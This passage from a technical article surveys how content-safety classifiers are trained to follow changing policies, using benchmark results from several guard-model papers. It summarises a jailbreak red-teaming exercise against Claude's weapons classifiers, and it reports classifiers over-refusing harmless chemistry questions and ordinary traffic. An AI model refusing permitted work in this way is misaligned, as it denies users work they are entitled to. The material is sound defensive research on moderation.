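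Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause this reversal. A model can fit wrong labels by putting weight on irrelevant features, and this weight hurts accuracy more when those features change. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in real data. They warn that in such cases, researchers who select models only by accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones for unfamiliar data.

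Policy datasets often have wrong labels and features specific to their source, so developers should check whether the pattern holds for their own classifiers. If they have several labelled sources, they can leave one out of training and use it as a second validation set. If the candidate models rank in roughly the same order on both sets, the ordinary validation score is probably good enough for choosing between them. If the order changes, the score on the held-out source is usually the better guide, provided that source resembles the texts the classifier will meet. The final test then needs another source, because a score on texts used to choose the model will be too high.

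## When the policy itself changes

A second validation set from another source measures how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar text, but not how well it will perform under a new rule, because the set's labels still follow the old one. The bank in the running example has this problem because its old policy forbade suggestions to groups of customers and its new one allows them.

An ordinary classifier takes only the text as input, so it gives "People within five years of retirement who hold most of their savings in cash could consider a bond fund" the same label before and after the policy change, and one of those labels is wrong. Its error rates under the two policies must therefore add up to at least the share of texts whose correct labels the change reverses.

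A policy-conditioned classifier takes both the policy π and the text x as input, so it estimates P(y | x, π) instead of P(y | x). In a decoder, the policy usually comes before the text, so every token of the text can attend to it. The phrase "could consider" can then lead to a different verdict when the policy contains an exception for groups. When the policy changes, the company edits the policy document instead of retraining the classifier, so it doesn't need even the few dozen new labels that agile classifiers require. Encoders that accept category names, such as GLiNER Guard, are a limited version of the same idea.

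Putting the policy in the input does not make a model use it, though. If every training example comes with the same policy, a model that ignores the policy can reach as low a loss as one that uses it. But if each suggestion to a group appears twice, once with the old policy and once with the new, and the two copies have opposite labels, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per example, while a model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero. The training methods below differ mainly in how often they create conflicting labels like these.

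### Existing guards on a financial policy

Many guard models already accept a policy in the prompt. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five of them can apply a policy they were not trained on. The test set, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 prompts and eight categories of risk, including confidential disclosure and misconduct in financial services. Each guard received the financial policy in its prompt, as did a general chat model from the same family. Aegis 2.0 was the familiar policy used for comparison. The table gives F1 scores.

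| Guard | Aegis 2.0, guard | Aegis 2.0, general model | FinancialRisk, guard | FinancialRisk, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On the financial policy, four of the five guards score below the general model they are paired with. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 55% of the financial violations, while its paired general model caught 83% with almost the same precision. The change of policy explains only part of that gap, since this guard also trails by 0.06 on Aegis 2.0. But the two ShieldGemma models match or beat their paired general models on the familiar policy and fall 0.10 to 0.16 behind on the new one. Safety training seems to have reduced their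 ability to apply instructions they have not seen before.

Liu and colleagues then reproduced the problem in training. They fine-tuned a general Llama model with 1 billion weights on 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0, always with the same 12-category policy. Its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on Aegis 2.0 and from 0.54 to 0.71 on FinancialRisk. However, the model also has to name the category a text violates, and its F1 for that task on FinancialRisk fell from 0.19 to 0.02, which is worse than picking one of the eight categories at random. The model had most likely memorised the old numbering. Category 8 is hate in Aegis 2.0 but risky social media headlines in FinancialRisk, so a model that uses the old numbering will nearly always give the wrong number.

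### Editing the policy during training

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, Augmented Policy Training (APT), which adds a second copy of every training example with the policy changed in one of two ways.

Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. Suppose the bank's policy lists harassment as S1, personal data as S2, personalised investment advice as S3 and fraud as S4. The £30,000 instruction has the label "unsafe, S3". If the program deletes harassment, investment advice becomes S2 and the label becomes "unsafe, S2", so the model can no longer succeed by memorising a number. The program always keeps at least one category that an unsafe text violates, so the text stays unsafe.

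In guideline editing, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrites a guideline or adds a category so that a permitted text becomes a violation. For the description of bond funds, it might add "Should not describe an investment product without a risk warning" to S3. If a text is harmless under any sensible policy, its label stays the same.

| Policy shown with the text | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
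| Original | The £30,000 instruction | Unsafe, S3 |
| Harassment deleted | The £30,000 instruction | Unsafe, S2 |
| Original | The description of bond funds | Safe |
| Risk warnings required | The description of bond funds | Unsafe, S3 |

Only the last two rows show the same text with opposite verdicts. Of the 24,096 added copies, 7,752 are of this kind, and all of them change the verdict from safe to unsafe. Liu and colleagues did not attempt the reverse because a text may violate several categories at once, and a language model would have to rewrite all of them correctly. The bank needs the reverse, since its new policy permits something the old one forbade, but APT does not train a model directly on such changes.

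The researchers tried the method on the Llama model and on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights.

| Model and training | Aegis 2.0 F1 | FinancialRisk F1 | FinancialRisk precision | FinancialRisk recall | FinancialRisk category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untrained | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Llama 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Llama 1B, APT | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
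| Gemma 2B, untrained | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B, APT | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The Llama result is impressive for such a small model, which equals the eight-times-larger Granite Guardian and loses nothing on the familiar policy. The Gemma result is much weaker, because APT only recovers what ordinary fine-tuning had lost on the financial policy and leaves the model no better than it was before any safety training. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that chatbots should refuse, the Gemma model caught 74% before any safety training, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% after APT.

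The Llama model's category F1 also remains low at 0.39, well below Llama Guard 3 8B (0.53) and ShieldGemma 9B (0.62). A company could not rely on the model to tell users which rule they had broken.

Some of the gain in F1 may come simply from flagging more text. Because every successful guideline edit produces a violation, APT raises the share of unsafe training examples from 51% to 67%. On FinancialRisk, recall rose and precision fell, as they would with a lower threshold. But the model flags no more readily on Aegis 2.0, where its recall is 0.87, compared with 0.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing ROC-AUC would show how much of the improvement comes from better ranking of unsafe text above safe text, but the published results include only precision, recall and F1.

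The two edits work best together. Ordinary fine-tuning on duplicated data gave a financial F1 of 0.67, so extra examples alone do not help. Deletion alone raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.77, about half of the gain from both edits. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67; the model caught every violation, but its precision was only 0.50. This may be because guideline editing paired every altered policy with the answer "unsafe", so the model learned to treat an unfamiliar policy as a sign of a violation. Deletion corrects this by adding altered policies paired with safe texts.

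FinancialRisk was not completely unseen either, because Liu and colleagues used 800 other examples from it as a validation set while developing the method. Their choices may therefore suit that policy. AIR-Bench, a separate benchmark based on regulations and company policies, gives some independent support: recall was 77% after APT, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. But AIR-Bench contains only violations, and the model caught 90% of them before any fine-tuning.

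### The same text under contradictory policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) took the idea of conflicting labels further. The model is a decoder with 9 billion weights, adapted with LoRA, that takes a policy and a text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. Its training data cover seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they then made three to five further versions of each by removing a definition or a subcategory, such as one protected group in a hate-speech policy. The same text appears under many of these policies, labelled as each one requires.

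Unlike APT, this gives the model practice in both directions. A strict policy might forbid every mention of a named investment product, and a permissive one might forbid only instructions to buy. Both policies would permit the description of bond funds, only the permissive one would permit "bond funds such as this one usually fall when rates rise", and both would forbid the £30,000 instruction. A model can get all the labels right only by reading what each policy forbids.

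The labels have to be right for this to work, and labelling every text by hand under 15 to 25 policies per area would cost too much. The researchers used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review only the texts on which the two sets of labels differ, and use them to find ambiguous wording.
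4. They revise the policy and repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

This is a sensible way to find vague sentences. If "consider someone's circumstances" and "take account of a person's situation" produce different labels, the policy probably needs a definition. But the procedure will not catch a mistake that SafetyKit makes under both wordings. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a clear policy as one on which independent human readers agree, but their stopping rule measures how consistent one automated system is. The requirement also excludes most value rules. "Respect the user's autonomy" would probably need so many definitions to pass that it would become a concrete rule.

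The researchers tested on texts and policy variants they had kept out of training, and on one public dataset, ETHOS. They published F1 scores, as percentages, for five of the seven areas.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Better of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test | 91 | 87 | 73 | 80 |
| Toxicity, own test | 90 | 75 | 49 | Not published |
| Sexual content, own test | 89 | 82 | 64 | 85 |
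| Self-harm, own test | 88 | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Harassment, own test | 73 | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Hate speech, ETHOS | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o on every test, a strong result for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card. But CoPE has an advantage on its own tests because their labels come from the same procedure as its training labels. Unlike GPT-4o, it has learned how SafetyKit and the reviewers interpret borderline cases. On ETHOS, where the labels come from elsewhere, its lead over GPT-4o disappears and its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks to one point.

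The held-out policies also closely resemble the training policies. They cover the same seven areas, follow the same format and fall on the same scale from permissive to strict. The results are therefore good evidence that CoPE can apply a revised hate-speech policy, but much weaker evidence that it can apply a policy on a subject outside those seven areas, such as investment advice.

### Questions about closely related categories

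Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion weights from Mistral AI, extends contradictory training to many more subjects. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and calculate the model's score from the probabilities of the two answers. They use a language model to rewrite a harmless text so that it violates one category but not a similar one. They then pair the rewritten text with a question about each category, so the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. This method produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples.

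Shieldstral's developers tested policy-following on their own benchmark, whose categories they designed separately from the training categories. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, OpenAI's open model that reasons about a supplied policy before answering. The developers also measured the effect of each stage on a validation set generated with the same language models as the training data. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

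| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Permitted examples flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | About 8 | 69 |
| With the generated pairs | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | About 50 | 72 |
| After merging three models | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | About 13 | 86 |

Calvi and colleagues credit the generated pairs with raising F1 from 61.1 to 84.4. But roughly 63% of the validation examples are violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 77. The model trained on public data scores below that, and most of the improvement comes from flagging far more examples, including permitted ones. Balanced accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The larger improvement came from merging the model trained on the generated pairs with the public-data model and a general chat model, by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Some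 of these changes may reflect a misplaced threshold rather than a change in how well the models distinguish the categories.

In the same experiments, LoRA scored 84.4 on this validation set and full fine-tuning scored 83.9, so the choice between them seems to matter little for following a policy.

### When each dataset has its own policy

A less direct approach is to combine datasets that already have different policies. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* to train Roblox Guard 1.0, which screens chatbot exchanges on the gaming platform Roblox. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 384,233 examples, using LoRA at rank 16. Some examples came from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, which kept their original categories, and about 174,000 were synthetic exchanges based on Roblox's own policy.

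In this training set, the policy changes mostly when the source of the text changes. A model could learn to recognise the style of a BeaverTails exchange and apply the BeaverTails rules without using the policy in the prompt. Training on the same text with different labels under different policies would rule out this shortcut, but this training set has no such examples.

The researchers retrained the model, leaving out one of three components each time. Reasons are explanations that a language model wrote for the labels. Varied order means the label, category and reason appear in different orders during training. The table gives F1 in per cent.

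| Test | Full model | Without synthetic data | Without reasons | Without varied order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 70.3 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| WildGuard, responses | 80.6 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 | 83.4 |

Reasons and varied order have small effects that differ from test to test, and both slightly lowered the score on Roblox's own policy. The synthetic data matter far more. Removing them cut the score from 79.6 to 20.3, which Nandwana and colleagues reasonably take as proof of their value. But because the synthetic examples were written to fit Roblox's policy, 79.6 is a score on a familiar policy.

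For a company with a new rule, 20.3 is the more informative score. It comes from a model trained on three public policies and then given Roblox's policy for the first time, in the prompt. Violations make up 31% of that test, so flagging everything would have scored 47. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 66.3. Invalid output may explain part of the 20.3, since the same version of the model gave no valid answers on another benchmark. Even so, training on the three public policies did not teach the model to follow Roblox's.

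The full model's results on other organisations' policies are mixed. It had the highest F1 of seven models on ToxicChat and the lowest on OpenAI's moderation test set.

### Long policies with exceptions

The tests so far mostly use one short rule or category list. Real policies have exceptions, and the investment-advice policy depends on them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies, and three levels. At the first level, the model can judge each rule separately. The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, as when a bank permits suggestions to groups only if it has the right authorisation. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so the model cannot rely on what it has already learned about safety. The average policy has 16 rules at the first level, 29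 at the second and 33 at the third.

A model must name every rule that a conversation violates and no others. The researchers ran the test in two ways, giving models either the whole policy at once or one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions attached. The table shows the percentage of conversations with a completely correct answer.

| Model | Whole policy, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | One rule at a time, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
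|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard 8B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |

These figures make the models look less accurate on individual rules than they are, because one mistake among 30 rules makes the whole answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how many violated rules each model missed or wrongly added, which implies that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of rules at each of the first two levels and between 6% and 9% at the third. The fall in its share of fully correct answers from 54% to 35% therefore comes largely from having more rules to judge.

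That does not explain the results for gpt-oss-safeguard. When the larger version received the whole policy, its error rate per rule rose from 6–8% at the first level to 11–24% at the second. Most of that increase disappeared when it received one rule at a time. So it can apply a rule with an exception but has trouble finding the exceptions that belong to each rule in a long document. Liao and colleagues found a related problem with judge models, which became more lenient when they applied all the rules together.

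A company using this kind of guard should probably split its policy into separate questions and include the relevant exceptions in each one. For investment advice, the question might be "Does this text recommend an investment to a particular person, not counting general information and suggestions addressed to a group?" The drawback is that ten rules then require ten passes through the model.

CoPE-B-S1, the newest model in the CoPE family, is meant to avoid that cost. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes an open model that answers many policy questions in one pass. Its software also processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result for later texts. A decoder allows this because the policy comes first and its tokens never attend to the text that follows. Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent, but questions asked together can still influence each other's answers.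 The company therefore suggests asking a question again separately when the verdict is uncertain and the stakes are high. On Zentropi's own policy steerability benchmark, the model scores 0.766, up from 0.634 for its predecessor.

The choice between these models may depend as much on hardware and speed as on accuracy. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and gives its verdict in one token. gpt-oss-safeguard is much larger and writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so each check takes longer.

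### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

A company may prefer to keep the classifier it has. Regime-Conditional Verification, the method that Sandoval and Topcu propose, leaves all of a classifier's weights unchanged and estimates when its verdicts are wrong under the company's policy. Write Y for the classifier's verdict, Y* for the label the company's policy requires, and h for the classifier's internal vector at the point of decision. A small probe estimates

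q = P(Y ≠ Y* | h, Y)

and the system reverses the verdict if q is above 0.5. This can work because the classifier began as a general language model, and its internal vectors still contain information that its own safety verdict ignores.

The method uses two probes, one for texts that the classifier passed and one for texts that it flagged. Suppose one number in h is high when a chatbot agrees to help with something harmful, and the company's policy forbids such agreement. A high value then makes an error more likely if the classifier passed the text, but less likely if it flagged the text. A single linear probe has only one weight for that number, so it cannot represent both relationships. Separate probes were more accurate than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

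Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets, with GPT-5 Nano supplying the labels under the company's policy. The table gives percentages.

| Classifier and dataset | Correct before | Correct after | Missed violations recovered | Permitted texts flagged before | Permitted texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 | 92.6 | 70 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
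| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 | 93.2 | 38 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 | 92.0 | 81 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 | 94.3 | 35 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 | 94.5 | 29 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 | 93.3 | 55 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Accuracy rose in every case. It rose most for the classifier whose own rules fitted the policy worst, but that classifier also flagged more permitted texts. WildGuard improved less and flagged fewer permitted texts.

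One experiment comes close to a real policy change. Its policy counted a chatbot's agreement to a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on such a clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their detection rates were about 12 points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained on. The probes narrowed that gap to within 1.8 points. They did not improve detection for WildGuard, whose training had covered the clause.

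The probes learn the policy only from labelled examples, so in practice the method resembles training a new classification head on frozen features, and a company needs new labels each time a rule changes. The probes also reproduce the labeller's interpretation of the policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against human labels, accuracy moved towards GPT-5 Nano's own level, which meant it fell in two of the six cases. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal vectors. A version that used only the classifier's score recovered far fewer of the missed violations, because the classifier had scored many of them as confidently safe.

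A monitor can detect changes in the traffic without labels by tracking how often the same probes estimate that a verdict is wrong. In a simulation with Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added texts from ten kinds of harm that the probes had not been trained on. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new texts made up about 12% of the traffic. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs with no change. In a separate simulation of 100 such changes, retraining the probes on at most 1,500 new labels restored the earlier performance in 79.

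This monitor would not detect a change in the policy. If the bank starts permitting group suggestions and customers keep writing as before, the texts, the internal vectors and the estimated error rates all stay the same, while the true error rate rises. Someone has to flag the change and supply new labels, starting with the texts it affects.

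## Training on text written by a generator model

A company that changes a policy or writes its first one has few labelled examples of the new rule. A language model prompted to write examples, called a generator model, can produce tens of thousands within hours. Developers call this text synthetic data. Augmented Policy Training and Shieldstral use generators to edit policies or rewrite existing texts, but a generator can also write most or all of the training set.

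### From a policy to labelled examples

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the startup Astroware AI, describes every step of this process for a guard model that screens prompts. A bank could follow much the same steps for its investment-advice policy.

A generator asked only for "violations of the advice policy" tends to write the same few obvious ones, so the developer first splits the policy into narrow subtopics, such as pension transfers, how to divide up savings, when to sell, and recommendations disguised as personal opinions. HaloGuard's policy has 2,940 subtopics.

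For each subtopic, the generator writes a violation and a near miss, which is a permitted text on the same topic with many of the same words. A violation might be "You have three children and £8,000 saved, so you should buy an index fund." Its near miss might be "Should you buy an index fund? This guide for parents explains how to compare fees on savings of £8,000." A classifier trained on many such pairs can't get the labels right by looking for "buy", "you" or a sum of money. Of HaloGuard's 1.26 million examples, 48% are near misses, 35% are violations and 17% are everyday permitted text.

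Generated text is usually cleaner, more explicit and longer than what people write. The developer can show the generator a real text and ask for the same tone and length, which might turn the violation into "3 kids and 8k put away? mate just go all in on an index fund". Any such change has to apply to both the violating and the non-violating text in a pair, or the style will predict the label. For example, HaloGuard's developers first translated only the violations, and the resulting model classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. They then translated both texts in each pair into 46 languages.

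A judge model checks each label against the policy. Suppose one in ten near misses actually breaks the rule, and the judge catches 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The share of wrong labels among the near misses that remain is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%

The judge model helps much less if it makes the same mistakes about the policy as the generator, which is likely when one model does both jobs. The developer also has to remove refusals, because generators often produce a refusal instead of the requested violation, and it can end up in the training data with a label. HaloGuard's developers found a Swahili refusal that their English keyword filter had missed.

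Next, the developer removes near-duplicates, for example by turning each text into a vector and dropping any text whose vector is too similar to one already kept. When the developer splits the data, a violation, its near miss and all their translations must go in the same split, just as several answers to the same question must.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion weights, averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven public test sets, compared with 86.3 for Qwen3Guard with a single mode. That is impressive for a model of its size, but the test text was somewhat like its training data because four of the seven sets (Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest) belong to datasets whose training portions supplied real texts for the generator to imitate.

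### Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard follows a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic developed the method to stop people from getting weapons information out of its Claude models. The constitution in the title is a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, restricted categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products.

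A language model without safety training writes questions across all the categories, then writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another model removes accidental refusals. Programs and language models then translate the texts, paraphrase them, put them into known jailbreak formats and combine these changes. The researchers add harmless text collected from contractors, so the training data is not purely synthetic. They fine-tune one classifier on prompts and another on responses.

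Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless examples generated from the list of permitted content improved detection of attacks by over 40% at the same false-positive limits, compared with using a fixed pool as the only harmless text. A classifier trained on few harmless texts close to the forbidden subject gives many such texts high scores, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the false-positive limit, and more attacks get through.

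Near misses with unreliable labels can harm training, however. The researchers left out examples from an automated attack generator for the chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories.

The researchers tested these classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from training. Claude refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. This is good evidence that training on some disguises helps against others, but it doesn't establish how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar subjects, because every attempt asked one of ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the 95% figure. The new disguises altered the prompts, so the responses may still have resembled those in the response classifier's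 training data.

### How these classifiers handle human text

Sharma and colleagues gave an earlier pair of classifiers a harder test, using attacks written by people. They invited 405 people to get ten forbidden questions answered, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying. In a random sample of the participants' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% succeeded once both classifiers were added. Classifiers whose training examples of violations all came from language models can therefore recognise violations written by people.

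This early system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version for the same subject wrongly refused about 1.7%, and attacks from the sample succeeded against it even less often, though nobody had designed attacks against that version. The researchers had added many more permitted categories, more training data and more disguises, and had reset the thresholds, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

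The next table shows where the chemical-weapons classifiers still over-flag. It gives the share of harmless texts they refused. The first two rows count only refusals beyond those Claude would have made anyway.

| Harmless text | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 |
| 1,000 users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4 |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.5 |
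| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the last figure to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers did refuse fewer such questions. The permitted list may also contribute, since most of its chemistry topics are everyday or school-level. Similarly, if a bank's generator wrote only beginners' questions about saving as permitted texts, its classifier might flag professional discussions of portfolio theory. The bank could fix this by generating professional-level permitted texts too.

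Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used an early version of the same kind of data, with about 70,000 synthetic prompts on biological weapons, half of them violations. Their test set included about 4,000 generated attacks and 2,500 from the human testers. They made some classifiers by retraining only the last layers of a large model. These did as well on the test set as some fully trained classifiers but had clearly higher validation loss, so a developer choosing by validation loss would have wrongly rejected them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that starting from a larger model improves performance on unfamiliar text, and that testing on data resembling the training set does not reveal this benefit.

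### Larger losses on subjective tasks

Weapons policies are fairly concrete, and generated examples may work less well for rules that people interpret in different ways. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared real and synthetic training data on ten tasks. Crowd workers judged which task in each pair was more objective, and the researchers combined 540 of these judgements into a ranking.

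GPT-3.5 generated 3,000 examples for each label. In one version, the prompt contained only a description of the task. In the other, each prompt also included a few real examples, drawn from a tenth of the real training data, and an instruction not to simply reword them. The researchers trained encoders on equal amounts of real and synthetic text and tested them on real text. The table gives macro-F1 for BERT, with the least subjective tasks at the top.

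| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no real examples | Synthetic, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between two things in a sentence | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony on Twitter | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion on Twitter | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
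| Sarcasm in news | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Without real examples, training on synthetic data lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points on the top four tasks and 27 points on the other six. With real examples, the losses fell to about 4 and 11 points. Li and colleagues also found that, within a single task, classifiers trained on synthetic text did better on texts whose labels people agreed on.

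Subjectivity may not explain the whole pattern. The real training data came from the same source as the test data, which gave it an advantage unrelated to who wrote it. Wullach and colleagues' hate-speech classifier lost about as much F1 when trained on other human datasets as classifiers lost on average across these ten tasks when trained on synthetic data without real examples. The humour result is also suspicious. If people disagree about what is funny, a score of 97% suggests that the real jokes differ from the other texts in some way besides being funny. A classifier could learn that difference from the real data but not from GPT-3.5's jokes. A company without labelled text of its own would learn more from a comparison between synthetic text and human text from another source.

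Even so, the results are a reason for caution about using generated training text for value rules. A generator asked for violations of "respect the user's autonomy" will write texts based on its own interpretation of autonomy, probably the most obvious violations. Every label will look clear because the generator wrote the text to fit it, and most of the texts that human annotators disagree about will be missing. None of the ten tasks involves a value rule, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the loss could be quite different for value rules or with a newer model. The company can reduce the risk by having people label real borderline texts first and showing those to the generator.

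### A narrow vocabulary of insults

Synthetic text can also be too repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied detoxification, in which a model rewrites a toxic sentence politely without changing its meaning. Training needs pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers had five language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of such pairs written by people, and of negative film reviews from another dataset, SST-2. They then trained the same small rewriting model on each set and tested it on toxic sentences written by people, using a joint score that combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency.

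| Training data | Joint score | Different insults in training | Different insults left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Synthetic, from film reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

Training on any of the synthetic sets gave worse results than training on the human one, by 5% to 11% when the sentences came from ParaDetox and by 25% to 33% when they came from film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to a narrow vocabulary. One generator used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

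The paper's own figures only weakly support this explanation. Across the ten synthetic sets, the number of different insults in training has almost no correlation with the number left after rewriting (about 0.1, in the opposite direction to what the explanation predicts). The set with the fewest different insults, 293, had 37 left after rewriting, while one with 363 had 49. The film-review sets had more varied insults on average than the ParaDetox sets but much lower joint scores, mostly because the rewritten sentences lost more of their meaning. These counts do not show how often each insult appears, so repetition could still matter.

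The task is also rewriting rather than classification. A classifier only has to recognise a bad sentence, not write a good one, and during pretraining it may have learned insults that never appear in the synthetic data. Violations of the advice policy also have no typical swear words, so the equivalent problem there would be a generator that begins nearly every violation with "Given your situation, you should".

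### Personas and several generators

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for synthetic hate speech. It varies the text mainly by giving the generator personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary speakers to write as. For example, a retired adviser who distrusts banks and a student excited about cryptocurrency would give the same bad investment advice in different words.

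Researchers inferred about 257,000 personas from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and added 200,000 general ones from an existing collection. From each set, they repeatedly picked the persona least similar to those already chosen, until they had 2,285 in total. Eight generator models then wrote positive and negative remarks about 34 identity groups in the voice of each persona. Six judges voted on each text, which was labeled hate speech if at least four voted that way. In a check of 400 texts, these labels matched the majority view of three people 87% of the time. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them labeled hate speech.

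DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned only on this set, averaged an F1 of 77.5 on four outside benchmarks. Cardiff-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on 13 existing hate-speech datasets, averaged 78.5, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights averaged 81.1 without training for the task. This is a strong result for a model with 184 million weights and no human-written hate speech in its fine-tuning data.

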